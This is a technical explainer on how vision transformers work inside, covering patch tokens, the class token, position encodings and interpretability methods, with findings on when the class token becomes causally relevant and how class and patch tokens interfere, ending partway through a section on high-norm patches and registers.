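# Inside vision transformers: the class token, position signals and the relations between patches

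## How a vision transformer turns patches into a class label

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into square patches and processing them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the design in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed as little as they could of the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) had proposed for machine translation.

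Most image classifiers before the vision transformer were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. This builds each pixel's two-dimensional neighbourhood into every layer. The designers of the original vision transformer built in the layout of the image at only two points, the cutting into patches and a resizing step for larger images. The model has to learn all other spatial relations from training, which takes more data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes) without strong regularization, their models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images, their largest model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as the best convolutional networks of the time.

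### From pixels to 197 tokens

Take ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels, and give it a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The number of patches is

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2} = \frac{224 \cdot 224}{16^2} = 196,$$

a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values, so 768 numbers. A learned matrix $E$ maps these to a vector of $D = 768$ numbers, the patch token. (The two sizes agree by accident. A patch 32 pixels wide holds 3,072 numbers, and the Base model maps those to 768 as well.)

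The network then puts one more vector in front of the sequence. This is the class token, written [CLS], an idea from the language model BERT. It is a learned parameter with no image content of its own. Finally the network adds a table of position vectors, $E_{pos}$:

$$z_0 = [x_{class};\ x_1E;\ x_2E;\ \dots;\ x_{196}E] + E_{pos}.$$

The result is 197 tokens of 768 numbers each. The position table has 197 rows, so the class token gets a position vector too, although some introductions, including Purdue University's *Notebook 4*, omit it. At this stage the class token is identical for every picture, so any information it holds about a particular picture at the end must have come through attention.

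### Twelve blocks of attention and MLP

The 197 tokens pass through twelve blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately (in ViT-B it widens the vector to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back). With LN for layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector before a layer reads it, block $\ell$ computes

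$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell.$$

MSA stands for multi-head self-attention, in which twelve attention heads work in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In ViT-B, the final class token before its last normalization is therefore the sum of its starting vector, 144 head outputs (12 blocks of 12 heads), 12 MLP outputs and some constant bias terms. Researchers can examine each term in this sum separately.

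Inside one head, each token $i$ yields a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of 64 numbers (768 divided among 12 heads). The head's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of all values:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\!\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{64}\right)}.$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

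Suppose there are only three patches, and the class token's query gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The head then computes $0.665\,v_1 + 0.245\,v_2 + 0.090\,v_3$, and the result goes through a further linear map before being added to the class token. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so a patch that scores one point higher than another always gets 2.718 times the other's weight.

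In the same example, without the division by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, the dot products would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first patch would take 99.97% of the weight. *Attention Is All You Need* suggests, without proving it, that scaling helps because the dot products of long vectors grow large and push the softmax to where its gradients are extremely small, which makes training hard.

A real head does this for all 197 tokens at once, so it produces 197 × 197 = 38,809 weights, and the whole network produces about 5.6 million per picture. A handful of attention maps shows only a very small part of these weights.

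After block twelve, the network normalizes the class token, and a linear classifier multiplies it by one learned vector per class to produce 1,000 scores, called logits. The class with the highest score is the label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a small MLP as the classifier during pre-training and a single linear layer for fine-tuning. The classifier does not use the 196 patch tokens (other designs average them instead of using a class token), so a patch can affect the label only if information from it reaches the class token, directly or through other patches. The twelfth block's changes to the patch tokens have no effect on the label because no later step uses those tokens.

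### Why position has to come from outside

Nothing in the attention formula refers to where a patch lies. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the tokens. Reordering the input reorders queries, keys and values alike. The table of weights $A$ becomes $PAP^\top$, the values become $PV$, and the output is $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Hence

$$\mathrm{Attn}(PX) = P\,\mathrm{Attn}(X).$$

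This property is called permutation equivariance. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proves it for the vision transformer, and *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) also gives a proof.

The consequence is stronger for the class token, whose output stays the same if it remains in first place and only the patches are shuffled. In the small example, the scores might now arrive as 0, 2, 1, with weights 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245, but each weight still belongs to the same patch, so the weighted sum is unchanged. Normalization and the MLP treat every token separately, so they don't depend on patch order either. The same argument applies to all twelve blocks, so without position vectors the final class token is unchanged, and randomly rearranging a photograph's patches would produce the same 1,000 logits.

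A patch's place in the sequence is different from its place in the picture. A trained transformer gets position only from the position vectors, as *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (2023) points out, so the patches can come in any order if each keeps its own position vector. Kutscher and colleagues trained separate vision transformers on six scan orders, including a spiral, and all of them reached about 37.5% accuracy on ImageNet. The spiral lowered the accuracy of Transformer-XL, a model that processes its input in segments with a memory, by 6.43 points. Each of these networks had learned position vectors for its own order, so the result is not evidence that a trained model would tolerate a scrambled picture, where the patch contents move but the position vectors stay put.

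**Absolute position embeddings** are the original way to encode where each patch sits in the image. The network learns one vector per grid position and adds it to the patch token once, before the first block. These vectors carry no information about the grid at the start of training, but by the end, nearby patches and patches in the same row or column have similar vectors. After the addition, the same 768 numbers encode both content and position, and later layers can move, copy or drop either. A larger image has more patches than there are learned vectors, so new vectors have to be interpolated between the learned ones.

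**Rotary position encoding** (RoPE) rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, so that the score between two patches depends on the offset between them. It adds nothing to the tokens and leaves the values unchanged, so position enters only through the attention weights, in every block. In *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, Heo, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how to adapt the method from language models to images, mainly because it works better when the image resolution changes.

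Either method distinguishes patches by position, but neither makes a network favour close neighbours. Candogan and colleagues found that such a preference still helps when data are scarce. In models that already had position embeddings, they multiplied attention scores by a mask whose values decrease with distance along several paths through the grid. This improved results from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples per task by 4.7% on average and by up to 8.7% on single tasks.

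### Tools for taking the network apart

Most methods for studying these components come from work on language models, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) still calls their use on vision transformers "emerging". *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) gives some reasons for this: patches are continuous rather than discrete symbols, attention usually runs between all tokens in both directions, and computations are harder to tie to meaningful units of the input.

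A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations of a frozen network. For example, a researcher might train a probe to predict a patch's position in the grid from its token. With 196 possible positions, a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time, so accuracy far above that shows that the token contains the patch's position in a form that a linear function can extract.

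*Ablation* means removing a component, or setting its output to zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. A drop in performance means little on its own, because removing almost any component causes a small one. So in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) compare each ablation with the removal of random components that are equally active.

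In *activation patching*, the researcher runs two pictures through the network, copies the vector of one token or component from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If its output moves towards that of the first picture, the copied vector affects the answer. Usually one picture is clean and the other is a corrupted version that lacks the thing of interest. With text, one can swap a single word, but an object in a photograph spreads over many patches. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, therefore cut out the whole object and use a second model to fill the hole with plausible background.

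A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Mannes and colleagues use 3,840 features for vectors of 768 numbers. The hope is that individual features, unlike the individual numbers in a vector, have a meaning, such as "this patch lies in the top two rows". To ablate a set $S$ of features, one subtracts their contribution, $\tilde h = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i d_i$, and runs the rest of the network on the result. A weakness of this method is that the autoencoder only approximates $h$, so the analysis misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

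A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that is sufficient for some behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues represent the network as a graph, with heads and MLPs as nodes and their contributions through the residual stream as edges. To test a candidate circuit, they replace the activations on every edge outside it with those from the corrupted picture. The circuit is faithful if the network's performance on its task stays within a margin $\epsilon$ of the original. A different subset might do equally well.

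### What can be decoded and what the network uses

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) cites work from 2019 that found probes could recover information a model does not use.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles in synthetic pictures whose objects fit the patch grid exactly, and it learned to do so without error. At each layer, they then trained probes to predict the count from different tokens and transplanted those tokens between pictures with different counts.

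By the middle layers, the probe can predict the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy. Yet transplanting the class token at that depth doesn't change the answer. The answer changes to the source picture's count only when the token is transplanted in the final layers. The objects' patch tokens show the opposite pattern. In the middle layers, they give a probe little information about the total count, but transplanting a single one can change the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, the probe can predict the count from them with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting them has no effect.

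Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers is still carrying information from the objects to the class token, so later additions outweigh a transplanted class token. They call this explanation preliminary. Part of the pattern follows from the architecture, since no change to a patch token after the last block can reach the classifier. The informative finding is that the patch tokens lose their influence before that point. The results come from one small model on toy pictures, with 20 picture pairs for the transplants. They show that the two measures can disagree, but give little indication of how often they do in models trained on photographs.

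A language-model experiment suggests that the gap can be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE features both by how strongly a truthfulness probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Ablating shared features flipped 10.5% of answers on average over five runs, compared with 5.9% for features only on the probe's list and 1.0% for random features. On held-out statements, the first two figures were 12.2% and 8.5%, so the features only on the probe's list had a weaker effect than the shared ones but still influenced the answers.

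### The main model families

Studies of these questions often use the same few models, which share the architecture above and differ mostly in their training and position signal.

- **Supervised ViT** learns from labelled images. The checkpoint that Mannes and colleagues treat as their main absolute-embedding model trained on ImageNet-21k (14 million images) and then on ImageNet.
- **DeiT-III** is an improved recipe for supervised training of the same architecture.
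- **DINO** learns without labels, from the requirement that different crops of one image yield consistent representations.
- **DINOv2** is its self-supervised successor, and the model in which register tokens, extra learned tokens without image content, became a topic.
- **DINOv3** is self-supervised as well, uses rotary encoding, and in its Base version has five tokens in front of the patches: the class token and registers.
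- **CLIP** learns from images paired with text. It scores a class by the dot product between the image's vector and the vector of a text that names the class.

The DINO models output a representation and need a classifier trained on top to produce a label. Mannes and colleagues could therefore measure how their edits affected ImageNet accuracy in only three of their four absolute-embedding models.

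## How the class token gathers evidence

The class token starts out the same for every image, and its value after the last block determines the label. Researchers have tried to find out at what depth evidence from the image reaches this token and which tokens hold it before then. The answer depends a good deal on whether they measure what information a token contains or how much worse the network performs without it.

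### The final vector as a sum

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took apart the sum that makes up the final class token in CLIP. The model multiplies this token by a learned matrix $P$ to get a vector comparable with text. Leaving normalization aside,

$$M(I) = P\,[z_0]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{MSA}_\ell]_{cls} + \sum_{\ell} P\,[\mathrm{MLP}_\ell]_{cls}.$$

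(The final normalization uses the mean and spread of the class token's numbers. For a given picture these two values are fixed, so normalization is just a linear map plus a constant, and the sum still works.)

The attention terms split further, into what each token $i$ contributes through each head $h$ of layer $\ell$:

$$c_{i,\ell,h} = P\,\alpha_i^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, z_i^{\ell-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the class token to token $i$, and $W_{VO}$ combines the head's value matrix with its output map. A ViT-B/16 yields 12 × 12 × 197 = 28,368 such vectors per image. Summing over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one per patch. An attention map shows only $\alpha$, so it can highlight a patch that contributes very little.

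To see which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced terms of the final sum with their averages over the ImageNet validation set. Replacing all MLP terms lowered the accuracy of ViT-L/14 from 75.25% to 74.12%, and of the smaller ViT-B/16 from 70.22% to 67.04%. Replacing the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when they replaced those of the last four too. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, so nearly everything that directly separates one class from another enters its class token in the last sixth of the network.

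These contributions lie in the space that CLIP shares between pictures and text, so sentences can also label them. For each head in the last four layers, an algorithm searched 3,498 sentences for the one that accounted for the most variation in the head's output. It then removed that sentence's direction and repeated the search. In ViT-L/14, the sentences chosen for some heads shared a single theme, such as colours, shapes, counts, places or letters, while those for other heads had no clear theme.

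The labels have some predictive value. The Waterbirds test set shows water birds on land and land birds on water, and models tend to classify them by background. When Gandelsman and colleagues averaged out the heads they had labelled as location heads, ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Averaging out ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five attempts. In the larger ViT-H/14, the same edit raised worst-group accuracy only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

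All of this concerns direct effects, because the replacement changes a term in the final sum while every later layer still receives the original output. Suppose an MLP in layer 10 marks a patch as striped, and a head in layer 22 carries this to the class token. The sum attributes the contribution to the head and the patch, not to the MLP. An early layer could therefore be indispensable and still look irrelevant in this analysis, which Gandelsman and colleagues name as a limitation.

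*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) covers some of what is missing by tracing the effect of single MLP neurons through later attention heads to the output. In a 12-layer CLIP model, the neurons with the largest such effects were in moderately late layers, and each mattered for fewer than 2% of pictures. So the MLPs influence the label, mostly by changing what attention later picks up.

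### Applying the classifier before the end

Let $E$ be the matrix of a supervised model's class vectors, one per row. Every token at every depth has the same dimension as the final class token, so multiplying any of them by $E$ gives a score for each class. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used this method to follow the class through the network without extra training. The method is called the logit lens in language models, and *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to find the layer where the correct class first scores highest.

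For each token, Vilas and colleagues computed a class identifiability score,

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{|C|},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. A score of 1 means that the correct class is first, and random ranking gives about 0.5 on average. The score is lenient. With 1,000 classes, a token for which 50 wrong classes beat the right one still gets 0.95. In the fifth layer of a ViT-B/16, according to *Lab Note*, a January 2026 post on a personal blog, the class token's identifiability is about 95% while the classifier picks the correct label only about 10% of the time.

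In all seven models that Vilas and colleagues tested, the mean score rose from block to block for both the class token and the patch tokens. By the last block, the correct class ranked first in 60.73% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.04% in ViT-B/16 and 72.58% in ViT-L/16, although the classifier was never applied to patch tokens when these three models were trained. The lowest figure, 52.09%, came from a model that classifies by the average of its patch tokens, presumably because the average can give the correct class even when many individual tokens don't.

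They then removed connections or tokens in ViT-B/32 and counted again how many patch tokens ranked the correct class first in the last block:

| Change to the network or input | Tokens counted | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attention between different patches | all patches | 60.73% | 0.12% |
| No attention from patches to the class token | all patches | 60.73% | unchanged |
| Background patches removed | object patches | 71.91% | 44.70% |
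| Object patches removed | background patches | 56.24% | 38.68% |

Patches therefore build up the class by exchanging information with each other rather than getting it from the class token. The class token can collect it from them. The 0.12% is close to the 0.1% expected from random guessing. But removing most of the attention in every block puts the network far outside its training conditions, so this result cannot show how much exchange is necessary. In the last row, more than a third of background patches still indicate the right class when the object is gone, so the class vectors themselves evidently include typical surroundings.

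Vilas and colleagues measured for how many tokens each attention and MLP layer's output favoured the correct class more than its input did. Attention layers did this at above-chance rates in at least part of the network, usually more for the class token than for patches. MLP layers did this at below-chance rates, except for a peak around the second-to-last block.

One can treat each hidden unit in an MLP layer as a small memory. The unit's input weights (the key) detect a pattern, and its output weights (the value) are the vector it adds when the pattern is present. Multiplying a unit's value by $E$ shows which classes the unit promotes. Vilas and colleagues found values in the late MLP layers that matched class vectors more closely than anything in the attention layers. The attention layers made weaker updates towards the correct class, but they started earlier and updated more of the patch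 tokens. In nearly all the models, the strongest units of the second-to-last MLP layers promoted the correct class more often in pictures that the model classified correctly. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not remove the units to test their effect.

This result is consistent with the negligible MLP terms in CLIP. An MLP in the second-to-last block can strengthen the class signal in the patch tokens, and the last attention layer can then carry that signal to the class token. In a sum of direct effects, the MLP's contribution would be counted only under the attention layer.

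Vilas and colleagues argue that the projection is better than a trained probe because it uses the same class vectors as the model. In some inner layers of ViT-B/32, their probes recovered the class more accurately than the projection did. But when they removed patches in the order of the probes' scores, the effect on accuracy showed that these scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered. The comparison is a little unfair to the probes, because the competing scores came from gradients, which estimate how much extra attention to a patch would help the class token. A probe on a patch has no access to that information. *Lab Note* also finds that probes trained for each layer do much better on the class token than the final classifier does. Early layers apparently store the class along different directions from the last layer, so a low score from the projection does not mean that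 the information is absent.

### Gradual accumulation or late readout

The class token may accumulate evidence gradually, with each block adding a little and the total determining the label. Alternatively, interactions between the patch tokens may produce most of the answer, which the class token then collects near the end, regardless of what it contained before.

The rising identifiability scores suggest that the class token gathers evidence gradually. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) also supports this view. It reconstructs a layer's activations from sparse features of that layer and the layers before it. For patch tokens, most of the contribution came from features of the same layer. For the class token, contributions came from across the depth of the network, and several early layers scored as high as the current layer or higher. The class token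 therefore contains information from throughout the network, but features that help reconstruct it may not help classify the image.

In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes at each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14 to predict the ImageNet class, either from the class token or from the average of the ordinary patch tokens. The ordinary tokens exclude high-norm patches and those that can replace them. The class token did worse than the patch average in the middle layers and overtook it only in the last layers. Some of this lag may come from the set-up, because averaging most of the 256 patches already pools evidence from the whole picture.

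The class token's attention also changes about halfway through the network. *HERO* (2025) compared the token's attention maps across the layers of CLIP ViT-L and found that the maps of layers 1 to 12 resemble each other, as do those of layers 13 to 24. A map from one half of the network is therefore a poor guide to the token's attention in the other half. High-norm patches can also distort the maps.

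The late picture has had experimental support since 2022. In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) mapped how strongly each patch activated individual channels in the hidden layers of the MLPs. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, a layer 5 channel that responded to gravel was active on the stones and not on the lizard. Attention lets every patch influence every other from the first block on, so the network must have learned to keep such information in place. In the last layer, by contrast, a channel that responded to shopping carts was active almost uniformly across the image.

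Ghiasi and colleagues applied the classifier of a ViT-B/16 to one patch token at a time after the last block. It was correct for 75.75% of pictures on average over patch positions and 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% for the class token. They compare the last layer to average pooling, and suggest that patch tokens are pooled too because all tokens share the same attention matrices. Their test shows that almost any patch token holds the label by then. They also conclude that the last layer most likely discards spatial information, but the test doesn't quite show this, since a token could hold both the label and its own location.

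A second experiment kept the class token out of the first eleven layers, so the patches attended only to each other. A class token, identical for every picture, was added in layer 12. This network still classified 78.61% of pictures correctly. One attention layer is therefore enough for the class token to collect most of the information it needs, provided that the earlier layers have processed the patches. The 5.6-point drop in accuracy could come from losing evidence that the class token normally gathers earlier, or from running the network in a way it was not trained for.

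*Lab Note* tests the same idea with a gentler intervention. It shuffles the class tokens within a batch of 128 pictures at a chosen layer, then lets the remaining layers run. All but about one picture per batch get another picture's class token. The replacement is a typical vector for that layer, so the network stays close to its normal conditions, but whatever the original token had recorded about its picture is lost. The post reports results for five models: a supervised ViT-B/16, DeiT, BEiT (which learns by reconstructing masked patches), DINOv2 and CLIP.

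In all five models, linear probes recovered the label from the class token more accurately with each successive layer, but shuffling affected the models' accuracy only in the last layers. As a check, the post switched off the other tokens that DeiT and DINOv2 use for classification, and shuffling in the last layer then reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The CLIP result deserves little weight because the post classifies with the average of CLIP's patch tokens, while CLIP itself uses the class token, so the class token could hardly have affected accuracy in this test.

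The post has not been peer reviewed, and it gives most of its results as curves. It concludes that the network never uses the early information, but the experiment can't show this. If later layers add the same evidence again, the early information could make the model more confident even though removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Measuring the correct class's score after each shuffle, instead of just whether it scores highest, would help settle this.

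Still, other experiments support the same conclusion. In Huang and Chang's counting study, transplanting the class token worked only in late layers, and their tests with more objects show roughly where the handover happens. When only one of four objects was left in the picture, transplanting that object's token from the full picture raised the count from 1 to 2 in layers seven to nine of twelve, but had no effect from layer ten on. The blog post does not test CLIP's own readout, but Gandelsman and colleagues did, and accuracy hardly changed when they replaced the direct contributions of the early attention layers.

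The class token accumulates label information gradually, but the network comes to depend on it only late. Probes measure only the accumulation, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions in a vector. How late the dependence comes varies with the model and the task. In CLIP it comes in the last four attention layers, while in the toy counting model it starts around the middle.

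### Do patches have to decode into class names?

If the patch tokens contain the answer before it reaches the class token, it seems natural to look for it by applying the classifier to them. The patches on an elephant should then score higher for "elephant" than the patches around it. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested how general this is.

The measure $A$ is the share of pictures in which the correct class has a higher average score over the object's patches, $S_{obj}$, than over the background, $S_{bg}$. A model is *aligned* if $A$ is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if it is below 33.3%, and *unexplainable* in between. For most models, the scores are computed from the tokens of the second-to-last layer, because no training signal reaches the patch tokens of the last layer.

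Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, most of them with $A$ above 90%. Two versions of DINOv2-L fell in the middle, and four models were inverted: the two smaller DeiT models and two trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that still work well when changed slightly. Inverted models still classify well. DeiT-S, with an $A$ of 1.4%, labelled 90.6% of the test pictures correctly, while a supervised ViT-S/16 of the same size, with an $A$ of 98.4%, labelled 88.3% correctly. The length of the token vectors does not explain the inversion, which persisted when Schaffer and colleagues measured only angles. Register tokens did not explain it either.

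All 41 CLIP-type models were inverted, with $A$ between 1.5% and 22.5%. Other researchers had noticed this in CLIP and treated it as a fault to repair. Schaffer and colleagues suspected that the inversion came from CLIP's training loss, which compares each picture with all the captions in a batch, so they trained a model with a loss that treats each picture-caption pair separately. That model was also inverted.

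A model can classify an image correctly even when its patch map is wrong. For example, let $w$ be the class vector for "cat", with length 1. Suppose an object patch holds $-2w$, the background patches hold zero, and the last attention head multiplies what it copies by $-1$. If the class token puts all its attention on the object patch, it receives $2w$ and scores 2 for "cat". But applying the classifier directly to the patches gives $-2$ for the object and zero for the background, so the map ranks the background higher. If both signs are reversed, the class token still scores 2, but the object patch now also scores 2 and ranks above the background.

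Schaffer and colleagues prove something similar for a toy transformer with a single attention layer. A number $\alpha$ in its value matrix sets the sign and size of what attention copies. For every $\alpha > 0$ and every $\alpha \leq -1$, there are weights with which the class token computes the best possible classifier, and the logits are identical across all these versions. The patch map is aligned on average when $\alpha > 0$ and inverted when $\alpha \leq -1$, and the difference between object and background approaches zero as $|\alpha|$ grows. Any training loss computed from the logits is therefore the same for every version.

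The theorem establishes which solutions exist but not which ones training produces. Experiments on that question used hundreds of small 12-layer networks, trained on synthetic pictures that each had an 8-by-8-pixel object somewhere in a field of noise. The contrast between object and noise had the largest effect. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the noise was much stronger than the object and inverted when it was much weaker. CLIP-type models were mostly inverted at both extremes and aligned when the two were about equally strong. These were only tendencies. In one configuration, three runs differed only in their random seed, yet one ended up aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable.

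The synthetic networks are far from real ones, and the toy model needs more dimensions than classes, while a ViT-B has 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes. But the survey of real models is enough to refute the general assumption. $A$ also has weaknesses. It counts a tiny difference between object and background as much as a large one, and a middling value can hide differences between groups of images. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L, for example, pictures of animals were inverted while the rest showed no clear direction.

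The problem weakens the 2023 results of Vilas and colleagues only to a limited extent, because their main models were standard supervised ones, and checkpoints of the same kinds have an $A$ of 97.5% or more. These scores suggest that the classifier's output on patches is meaningful in those models. They don't confirm the identifiability rates, because $A$ compares regions for one class while identifiability ranks all classes within one token. In a DeiT-S or a CLIP model, the same map would highlight the wrong part of the image, so anyone who uses the projection on patches has to check the model first.

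A patch can also score low and still contain evidence. Gandelsman and colleagues also made heatmaps for CLIP, but from the contributions $c_{i,\ell,h}$, which are the patch tokens after the attention weights and value matrices have been applied. These maps correctly separated objects from background for 75.21% of pixels, compared with 65.67% for raw attention and 70.27% for the best other method tested. However, Gandelsman and colleagues first subtracted the average map over all classes, which could have removed a general preference for the background, so the contrast with the inverted maps may not come only from measuring at a different point in the model. *TraceCLIP* (2026) builds on the same quantity, comparing each patch's contribution to the class token with text to describe what that patch shows.

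## How class and patch tokens interfere: normalization, high-norm patches and registers

A vision transformer processes the class token and the patch tokens through the same layers with the same weights. The class token summarizes the whole image, while each patch token must also keep information about its own square for dense tasks such as segmentation (labelling every pixel) or depth estimation. These two functions can interfere with each other, and in most experiments on this, the interference harms the patch tokens more than the class token.

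### How normalization separates the two kinds of token

In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the class token and the patches before and after each type of layer in DINOv2 ViT-L, averaged over 1,000 pictures and all blocks. Attention and MLP layers made the class token and the patches more alike, while the LayerNorm before attention reduced their similarity to about zero. In a comparison of several pre-trained models, this LayerNorm pushed the similarity below zero in DINOv2 and DeiT-III, and close to zero in two DINOv2 variants with added components to counter high-norm patches. Similarity among the patches stayed positive and fell only slightly.

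This is odd at first sight, because LayerNorm applies one formula to every token:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's own numbers, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors that all tokens share, and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. The formula is the same for class and patch tokens, but $\gamma$ can still separate tokens that differ in certain dimensions by keeping those dimensions and shrinking others.

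The class token $c = (3, -3, 1, -1, 0, 0)$ and the patch $p = (3, -3, 0, 0, 1, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 18/20 = 0.9, because both are large in the first two dimensions. Both have mean zero and the same spread, so subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$ doesn't change their similarity. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 in the first two dimensions and 1 in the others, with $\beta = 0$, the vectors become $(0.3, -0.3, 1, -1, 0, 0)$ and $(0.3, -0.3, 0, 0, 1, -1)$, up to a common factor, and their similarity drops to 0.18/2.18 = 0.08. A second patch with the same pattern as $p$ would still have a similarity of 1 with it. The similarity between $c$ and $p$ would fall below zero if they had opposite signs in the dimensions that stay large.

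Real models have dimensions of this kind. Marouani and colleagues found dimensions in a DINOv2 ViT-L that were very large in the patch tokens and almost zero in the class token. The two kinds of token shared fewer large dimensions in deeper layers.

Marouani and colleagues conclude that the network uses capacity to tell class and patch tokens apart when it could use that capacity for better features. The similarity measurements alone don't show this, since separating the tokens might not take any capacity away from the features. A better test is to give the two kinds of token separate weights and see whether anything improves.

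### Separate weights for the class token

In the modified models, the class token and the patches pass through different copies of certain layers but still attend to each other. Each token goes through only one copy, so the amount of computation stays the same. The main experiments used DINOv2 ViT-L with an attention bias, which is an extra learned key and value in every head that prevents high-norm patches without adding tokens. Segmentation scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100, averaged over three benchmarks.

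| Layers with separate weights | Extra parameters | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (higher is better) | Depth error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 85.4% | 64.5 | 1.232 |
| Normalization, all blocks | 0.05% | 85.1% | 65.6 | 1.178 |
| Query, key and value matrices, first third of blocks | about 8% | 85.4% | 64.7 | 1.211 |
| Both of the above | 8% | 85.2% | 66.6 | 1.165 |
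| Normalization in all blocks, MLP in first third | 22% | 85.1% | 65.2 | 1.189 |

The best version gained 2.2 points on two of the three segmentation benchmarks and 1.8 on the third, while classification barely changed. Model size can't explain the gain, because separate MLPs added the most parameters but did slightly worse than separate normalization alone. Separate query, key and value matrices helped only when combined with separate normalization, which fits the finding that LayerNorm separates class tokens from patch tokens in ordinary models.

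With separate normalization everywhere, giving the class token its own copy of all other layers in the first half of the network raised the segmentation score to 65.7. Doing the same in the second half left it at the baseline of 64.5. The inputs differ most in the early layers because the class token starts as a learned vector that looks nothing like a patch.

The method doesn't help every model. It improved DINOv2 models whether they used registers, an attention bias or neither, but the gains were smaller for the Base size and mixed for Huge. In supervised DeiT-III, the Base model improved but the Large model did not. The Large model's segmentation score fell in the second half of training with or without separate weights, perhaps because its training loss doesn't reward good patch tokens.

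CaiT, a design from 2021, separates the tokens more completely. The patches go through the main blocks alone, and the class token joins only afterwards, in two "class-attention" layers that collect information from the patches. When Marouani and colleagues trained CaiT with the DINOv2 recipe, it reached 84.0% on ImageNet, compared with 85.3% for the standard design, and 43.5 on the segmentation benchmark ADE20K, compared with 45.7. With an attention bias in both designs, the gaps narrowed, and CaiT reached 85.2% against 85.4% on ImageNet and 45.3 against 46.2 on ADE20K. They used hyperparameters chosen for DINOv2, which may have put CaiT at a disadvantage. Still, keeping the class token out of the main blocks evidently isn't enough to improve the patches, so the problem seems to lie more in the shared weights than in the contact between the tokens.

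### High-norm patches and register tokens

In some models, the conflict is severe enough that a few patch tokens stop describing their patches. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found this by investigating bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps. In the 40-layer giant version, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100 at the output, but 2.37% had a norm above 150. These high-norm patches began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of training.

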